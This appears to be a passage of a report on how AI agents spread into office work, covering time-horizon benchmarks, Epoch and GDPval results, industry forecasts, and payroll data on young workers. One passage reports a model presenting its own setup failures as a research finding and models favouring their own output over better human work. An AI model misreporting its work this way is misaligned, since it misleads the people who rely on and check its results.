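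Agents are also spreading more widely to new people than to new kinds of work. OpenAI classified more than 10 million messages from business customers and found that nearly 75% of those sent to agents were about coding or operating computer systems. Running systems and agents accounted for 32% of messages in recruiting and 26% in sales. Almost 60% of designers' messages to agents were about coding. Johnston and colleagues found that sales, marketing and recruiting staff often use Codex to produce documents, but that most use in nearly every group is technical.

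When a recruiter asks an agent for a script that sorts applications by qualification, the agent has reached a new department but is still writing code, which it already did well. Agents may spread through offices largely by turning parts of other jobs into small programs whose results people can check. That would help most with repetitive work on lists and records, and least with negotiating, advising and deciding.

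OpenAI, which sells Codex, reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic used it to rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, and that product teams there finished weeks of research on competitors in hours. Only the second claim concerns work outside software, and OpenAI doesn't mention how long people spent checking the research or whether anyone later found mistakes in it.

### How far time horizons reach beyond software

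METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR arrives at its estimates. It first works out how long a human expert needs for each task. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can take the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

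Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so they need to know the horizon at a higher success rate. With β set to 1 for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and 95% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and 25 minutes. On the same assumption, a tenfold increase in the 50% horizon would raise the 95% horizon to about 14 hours.

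METR (2026) warned in January that horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where the model had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. Much office software can be operated only this way. If the same ratio held today, a 27-hour horizon in software would mean 16 to 40 minutes on such tasks, though the ratio comes from older models and may well have shrunk. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

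How long a task takes a person isn't always a good guide to how difficult it is for a model. In SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI built from paid freelance programming jobs, models did not succeed less often on higher-priced jobs, although those jobs usually take people longer. METR had no explanation for this.

The writer Ramez Naam criticizes the use of these curves more directly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

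The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months, so the gap alone does not rule out a quick spread. The slower growth in real work that Naam reports matters more, because a constant gap would mean only a delay, while a widening one would mean that benchmarks were becoming a worse guide to real work. But four months is a short period for judging a trend, and Naam estimated some of the METR horizons from models' scores on a separate index instead of using METR's own measurements.

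### Work that is hard to score

METR has begun to test models on work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, while on METR's coding and optimization tasks they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

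The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. It graded the results against the standard it applies to its employees, where a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In the October 2026 round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%.

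The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

Epoch tested six models in November, including two newer ones. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so the best average had risen 17 points in under a month. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a concern for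 firms that plan to have one model check another.

How much time an 82% score saves depends on where the faults are. If a task takes ten hours by hand and the faults are spread evenly, an employee might spend two hours finding them and 1.8 hours fixing them, saving 6.2 hours. If the missing 18% is the hard part and takes five hours to fix, the saving falls to three hours. If the fault is in the setup, as with the token budget, the employee may have to start again and lose the two hours spent checking.

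Epoch's test also misses some progress because it drops tasks that models have mastered, so its results don't show how many there are. Once Fable 5.1 could produce acceptable basic charts on most first attempts, Hong and colleagues removed that task from the set, and Epoch now partly automates it.

Results on GDPval are more favorable. In the original 2025 results, graders rated the best model's output as at least as good as an expert's in just under half of cases. OpenAI reported a share of 83% for its GPT-5.4 model in March 2026. GDPval graders judge which of two finished pieces is better, whereas Epoch asks whether it would accept the piece. A model's memo can be better than an expert's rushed one and still need another draft before it goes to a client. Models tested on GDPval also receive a complete brief, and writing the brief is often a large part of the job.

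In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis (2026) object to GDPval choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite poor results in software engineering, which is some evidence against using a model's coding skill to predict its skill in other fields.

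The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave the most discouraging result. It tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, many of which involve design, video or other visual work. In October 2025 the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. METR's time horizons for software tasks have grown about tenfold since then, so the result is most useful as a baseline for later comparisons. Coding agents were already everyday products at the time, so it does show how far benchmark scores could exceed performance on paid work.

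### Law, finance, health care and sales

Field trials of agents in these professions are scarce, so most of the evidence is about use and not results.

Law has the fastest reported growth and one of the lowest levels of use, at 1.9% of the average legal worker's tokens. Anthropic's report on its own staff found that the company processed more contracts per person as agents spread, but did not compare contract quality with and without agents. Some jurisdictions restrict legal advice from AI. Kapoor and colleagues cite such bans as an example of protecting existing institutions in a way that holds back progress.

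OpenAI lists 16 ways its finance team uses agents. One agent links e-mails to banking projects and drafts replies, and another keeps profit-and-loss reports consistent across spreadsheets and dashboards. The numbers in these jobs should agree, so a reviewer can check the work quickly. The list includes no error rates, and OpenAI's finance team has colleagues who can repair the agents.

Health care ranked sixth or seventh among the eight industries that OpenAI compared, on all four of its measures of AI use. An older failure helps explain the caution. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a program by the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed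 antibiotics, so it partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. The program was not an agent and works quite differently from a modern language model, but the episode shows how a test can go wrong when nobody outside the developer has checked what it measures. A wrong alert in a hospital also does more harm than a bad draft in a marketing team.

OpenAI gives the example of a useful sales agent that draws on a team's playbook, the customer database and past proposals to draft a reply for a person to review. The draft can be useful right away, but a sale may take months to close, and the quality of the reply is only one reason a customer buys.

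The closest thing to a trial of agents in general office work is a 2025 field experiment with an AI assistant by Dillon and colleagues, which Johnston and colleagues cite. It gave workers a tool for e-mail, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on e-mail, but there was little sign that they did more tasks or different ones. This fits the first stage of the electrification story, but one would also expect it from a tool that drafts text and leaves every decision to the worker, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks.

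### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Findings on use mostly suggest that agents will spread quickly to other work, while findings on the quality of open-ended work mostly suggest a slower spread. People who expect a quick spread and people who expect a slow one can accept the same facts. They disagree about how fast agents will improve at work that is hard to check and how fast ordinary firms will reorganize, and these two rates need to be measured separately.

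Measuring the quality of the work would require keeping a fixed set of office tasks for several years, including the ones that models have mastered. Every few months, people who would have to use the results could grade them without knowing who or what produced them, and record how long checking took. If agents reach a given score on open-ended tasks a steady year or two after reaching it on checkable ones, the view that agents will spread quickly is right and the difference is only a delay. If the delay keeps growing, Kapoor and colleagues are right about the chasm. Epoch's test comes closest, but it covers one small organization and changes its tasks.

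A large insurer or law firm could test the effects of connected records, training and new review rules by giving every department the same agent, keeping the model fixed, and randomly choosing which departments get these changes first. It would then count the claims settled or contracts signed, and how many were later reopened. OpenAI's own figures can't be used to separate these effects, because it introduced several of the changes within a few months while its product was also changing. A clear gain within a year would suggest that electrification, which took 40 years, is a poor guide to the pace of agent adoption. If the connected departments produced more drafts but no more finished work, the result would resemble early factory electrification, when replacing a steam engine with a single electric motor did little to raise output.

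## Company profits and jobs compared with forecasts of broad automation

Companies have adopted agents much faster than agents have changed their profits or payrolls. In a mid-2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their company's profit, the same share as a year earlier. The number who reported staff cuts because of AI was less than half the number who had expected them. The clearest change in US employment is that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for jobs that AI can partly do. Economists disagree about how much of that change AI has caused.

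### The forecasts and their record

Gartner has made some of the most specific forecasts about agents. It sells advice to companies that buy technology, so it benefits both when agents look important and when they look hard to use well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about office jobs. He offered it as a warning, but predicting that AI will replace workers also promotes Anthropic's products.

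The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops ways for AI agents to work with each other. The report attributed many failures to tools that could not learn or remember, and recommended agents that can.

| Forecast or claim | Made | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
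| Agents will resolve 80% of common support problems alone and cut operating costs by 30% (Gartner) | March 2025 | 2029 | Open |
| Companies will cancel over 40% of agent projects (Gartner) | June 2025 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Up to 40% of business applications will include agents for specific tasks (Gartner) | August 2025 | 2026 | Due now, but hard to prove wrong |
| No Fortune 500 company will have eliminated human customer service (Gartner) | September 2025 | 2028 | Likely to come true |
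| AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs (Amodei) | May 2025 | 2030 | Far off so far |
| 95% of organizations get no return from generative AI (NANDA) | Mid-2025 | A claim about 2025 | Overstated as usually quoted |

How close AI agents are to resolving 80% of common customer service problems, as Gartner (2025) forecasts, depends largely on which problems count as common. Fin's sellers already report an average resolution rate of 76%, while agents resolve 30% of all inquiries for Forrester's hypothetical Zendesk customer. If common problems made up three-eighths of that company's inquiries and agents resolved no others, they would already be resolving 80% of the common ones.

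The forecast of a 30% cost reduction is harder to meet, because common problems tend to be quick to resolve. Suppose half of a firm's customer contacts are about common problems and take a worker five minutes each, and the other half take 15 minutes. Agents that resolve 80% of the common contacts would save only 20% of the workers' time, and the firm would still have to pay for the agents.

According to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), Gartner expected cancellations because of rising costs and unclear business value. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. A high cancellation rate would not mean that agents had failed, since a firm could drop four of ten trials and keep the other six. In McKinsey's survey, a fifth of respondents said operating costs had limited their company's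 use of AI, which gives some support to Gartner's concern about costs.

Two of the forecasts are easy to satisfy. Gartner predicted that "up to" 40% of business applications would include agents, so any lower share also fits. Its September 2025 forecast that no Fortune 500 company will eliminate human customer service fails only if one of them dismisses all its support workers. Even Klarna and Salesforce, which advertised their savings on support, kept human support workers.

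Of the organizations NANDA covered, 60% had looked into AI tools built for specific tasks, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into use. NANDA's 95% is therefore the share of organizations that had not put a tool into use, although it is often quoted as the share of pilots that fail. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The report drew on interviews at 52 organizations, 153 survey responses and a review of public AI projects, which is too little to estimate a failure rate for the whole economy.

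Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level office jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) note in their study of young workers. Newer forecasts give ranges or scenarios instead of one number. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes Anthropic's outline of the US job market under three levels of disruption. Scenarios like these reflect uncertainty better but are harder to prove wrong.

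In *Workforce in motion*, a report from McKinsey's research institute, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of six million to 16 million. They also think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. They expect most of the decline in low-paid work, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport. US statistics count customer service representatives, but not software developers, as office support.

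### What companies expected and what they report

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. At the large companies, 31% of respondents reported scaling coding agents.

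The share of respondents who credited AI with some profit barely changed, at 37%. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and described its value as significant, and that share did not change.

The 37% is a share of respondents and doesn't measure how much profit they made from AI. A company where AI's share of profit rose from 1% to 4% would count the same in both years, so total profits from AI could have risen while the percentage stayed flat. The respondents may also misjudge AI's effects. More than 70% of those who described their own use of AI were executives or senior managers, and 80% of all respondents said that AI had made them more productive. METR's volunteers believed the same about themselves when AI was slowing them down.

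Individual departments report more savings than whole companies do. Among respondents whose companies used AI in service operations, the category closest to customer support, 38% said it had lowered costs there. Among those whose companies used it in software engineering, 33% said the same. Most of these reductions were 10% or less.

Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million, costs of $90 million and a profit of $10 million, and support accounts for 5% of its costs. Cutting support costs by 10% would save $450,000 and raise profit by 4.5%. That would be valuable, but ordinary changes in sales and prices could easily hide it, so an executive asked about AI's effect on profit might reasonably answer "none".

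Respondents also overestimated how much AI would change the size of their workforce.

| Effect of AI on total staff | Expected in 2025 for the next year | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |
| Don't know | 12% | 13% | 8% |

Fewer companies cut staff than expected, but fewer added staff too. Respondents seem to have overestimated how much AI would change staffing in both directions. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap.

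McKinsey, which sells advice on reorganizing companies, says profits are weak because most companies have not reorganized. Nearly three-quarters of its high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the comparison with factory electrification. But there were only 92 high performers, and a company that is already doing well can more easily afford a redesign.

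The McKinsey survey also overrepresents companies that use AI. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their company used it regularly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, found that about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

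Companies now predict whether they will use AI more accurately than they predict what it will do for them. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a 2026 US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. Adoption was at first slower than firms had expected, then faster, and more recently close to expectations. According to TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

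The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that predictions of AI use were, on average, within two percentage points of actual use. That is a small error when a fifth of firms use AI, but it was a large one in 2023, when only a few percent did. Because these figures are shares of all firms, mistakes by individual firms can cancel out. If ten firms that planned to adopt AI didn't, and ten that hadn't planned to did, the predicted total would still match the actual one.

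To see whether early adopters achieved their goals, Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons firms gave in 2019 for using AI, such as automating tasks or expanding their range of products, with later changes in each industry's output and inputs. The link was often unclear, though industries that used AI later used more research and development. The adopters of 2019 had neither chatbots nor agents, so the comparison is better evidence about managers' forecasts than about today's technology.

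### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may be affecting jobs comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used data from ADP, a large US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much AI could speed up their tasks, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that are also used to calculate observed exposure. They then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

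Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is the shortfall relative to other young workers (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy.

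The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. After 2022, young workers in both the most and least exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs.

The gap also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) from those in which they work on tasks with it (augmentation). Young workers' employment fell where automation was common, but not in the same way where augmentation was common. For workers over 40, more augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment. These results are consistent with AI replacing knowledge learned from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge gained from years on the job.

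Customer support fits that explanation well because it has many written procedures. In software, an agent can write the small fixes that teams once gave to beginners, while choosing what to build still takes experience. The earlier results on coding agents are consistent with this. But the gap remains when the researchers leave out computer occupations and technology firms, so software alone doesn't explain it.

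Agents could have caused at most about four of the gap's 19 points, because the other 15 were already there in July 2025, when coding agents were only starting to become everyday products. Chatbots and code completion, employers' expectations of AI, or something unrelated to AI might have caused the earlier part.

The trend allows a rough check of Amodei's forecast. The shortfall grew by four points in 11 months, and at that pace it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of half. AI may not have caused the whole shortfall, so this comparison could make the forecast look more accurate than it is. But it also assumes a constant pace, even though the models are improving quickly.

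### Unemployment and pay

Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among workers with the highest observed exposure, but they found tentative signs of slower hiring. People aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that barely reached statistical significance.

Those findings are compatible with the payroll data. Surveys assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. That graduate may be working in a café or studying for another degree. Unemployment can therefore stay low in an occupation where employers have almost stopped hiring newcomers.

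Evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted the number of workers, not their base pay. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) studied 321 occupations and found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Their data cover workers of all ages, so they could easily miss a fall in hiring among the young. Edlich and Slok work for the investment firm Apollo. Their largest effect, a 24.3% decline, is among low-paid service workers, which is surprising if AI is mostly used in offices.

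### The missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers white-collar jobs as a whole. It puts the US total at about 31.9 million, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown stress that the shortfall comes from companies not hiring, rather than from layoffs.

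Less than half of the 1.5 million is an actual fall. The rest is growth expected from the old trend, so the estimate depends on whether that trend would have continued without AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements open to beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, while it barely changed across the whole economy.

Axios reports in *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) that employment in the main white-collar industries peaked in November 2022 and then fell by 1.9%, though their output kept growing. These industries had added an average of 569,000 jobs a year in the 2010s. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, concludes that they are driving a rise in productivity across the economy.

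The peak came in the month of ChatGPT's release, before any company could have reorganized around it, so something other than AI must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

### Developers and support staff

In projections published in 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of customer service representatives to fall by about 5% between 2024 and 2034, from about 2.8 million, as companies automate more of their tasks. But it expected the number of software developers, testers and quality analysts to grow by 15% over the same period, from about 1.9 million.

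The Bureau counts computer programmers, who mainly turn others' designs into working code, separately from developers. There were only about 120,000 programmers, and the Bureau expected their number to fall by about 6%. Programmers and support staff, the two occupations with the highest observed exposure, are therefore both projected to shrink. Developers also decide what software should do, and the Bureau expects demand for that work to grow.

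Massenkoff and McCrory found the same tendency across occupations. For every ten percentage points of additional observed exposure, projected growth to 2034 was about 0.6 points lower. An occupation as exposed as programming, at 74.5%, would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less over the decade than one with no exposure. The difference is modest, and it isn't independent evidence that AI reduces employment, because the Bureau's staff already consider automation in their projections.

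The recent record for young developers is much worse than the ten-year outlook, so the field could keep growing while becoming much harder to enter. In the 2025 version of their study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Palmer (2026), in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, reports data showing that the job market for recent computer science graduates is about as bad as in a major recession.

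### Other explanations for the missing jobs

Interest rates are the most common alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in young workers' employment. US rates rose sharply from 2022, which made it expensive to expand, and technology companies that depend on investors' money suffered most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 17.9% relative to the least exposed fifth, or 17.8% after the adjustment. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The same researchers argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why beginners fared worst.

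Companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, when demand for online services jumped. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists both the correction of that over-hiring and automation as causes of the decline. If companies were only correcting their over-hiring, employment of exposed young workers should have returned to its earlier level relative to others and stayed there. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it had returned to that level by November 2022 and has since fallen below it. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, still thinks the correction in technology hiring played a part, even though newer research on college majors strengthens the case that AI contributed.

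Offshoring is a serious alternative explanation for the decline in US customer support jobs, given how much call centers in the Philippines have grown. A job that moves to Manila disappears from US payrolls just as if an AI agent had taken it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the pattern they found broadly remains when they consider outsourcing and remote work. But their test covers all occupations together, so offshoring could still explain much of the decline in support. Comparing US support jobs at companies that use contractors abroad with those at companies that don't could test this.

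The hardest objection to answer is that many exposed occupations require a degree, and the job market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. When the researchers adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 17.9% decline shrank to 9.1%. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work too reduced it to 8.0%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers reply that the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That is possible, but it can't be confirmed with the same data.

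The evidence has other weaknesses. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers another report, which concludes that AI is not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in exposed jobs, but 19% is almost certainly too high an estimate of its effect.

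### Why good results on tasks can coexist with flat profits

Time saved by agents raises a company's profit only if the company cuts its payroll or sells more. Suppose 50 developers each save six hours a week with agents. That is 300 hours a week, or seven and a half full-time jobs, worth $1.5 million a year if a developer costs $200,000 a year. If the company keeps all 50 developers and customers pay no more for the extra software, profit falls by the cost of the agents, which is $500,000 a year at $10,000 per developer.

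Some of the extra work also never reaches customers. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases increased less than the amount of code written. Most firms in the Census survey used AI only to augment tasks, which rarely removes a whole job. If every shop can answer customers more cheaply, competition may lead each to lower its prices or offer better service, so customers benefit while profits stay the same. Flat profits are therefore weak evidence that agents have no economic value.

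Demand affects jobs in a similar way. If agents let a developer produce 30% more, a company needs the same number of developers only if it wants 30% more software. Demand may well grow that much, since 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their companies had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. Demand for support has less room to grow because, for example, the number of late parcels customers ask about depends mostly on how many parcels are shipped. This would explain why official projections show jobs rising for developers and falling for support staff, although Slok expects companies to buy more calls as they get cheaper.

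The two fields are also small, with fewer than five million of the roughly 160 million jobs in the United States. If agents eliminated a tenth of the jobs in both, total employment would fall by about 0.3%, which economists could hardly distinguish from normal fluctuations. Companies can cut that many jobs over a few years just by not replacing people who leave.

Profits and productivity may need more time to grow. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists took about 13 years to agree on an explanation, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). There are already faint signs of growth. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels found in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* that output grew more after 2020 in state industries whose workers reported using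 AI more. Employment there was also slightly higher, though that estimate was imprecise. AI may not be the cause, since richer and faster-growing places may adopt it sooner.

### Where that explanation might fail

Delay can be used to explain any disappointing result, so the argument needs a date by which the gains should appear. If it is right, the companies that adopted agents earliest should also profit first. McKinsey's figures are not encouraging, since the share of companies scaling AI rose from 38% to 44% in a year while the shares with any profit effect and with a large one did not change. If large companies that began scaling agents in 2025 still report no increase in profit in 2027, slow reorganization will be a less convincing explanation, and it will be more likely that the savings are small.

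Effects that are small today could still grow. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, a firm hands a whole chain of steps to AI only once the AI passes a quality threshold, so jobs could change suddenly after years of little change. Current agents are much better than those most companies were using when McKinsey ran its survey. A general slowdown in hiring could also hide the beginning of such a change, since employers who aren't hiring have no need to lay anyone off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with tentative evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees, which would be an early sign of this change if it holds up elsewhere.

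Fewer than half as many respondents reported job cuts in McKinsey's 2026 survey as had expected them in its 2025 survey. If the share who now expect cuts, 39%, is too high by the same proportion, about 17% of respondents will report them in the next survey, in mid-2027. A figure close to 39% would mean that managers had stopped overestimating AI's effect on jobs, or that agents had begun to catch up with the forecasts.
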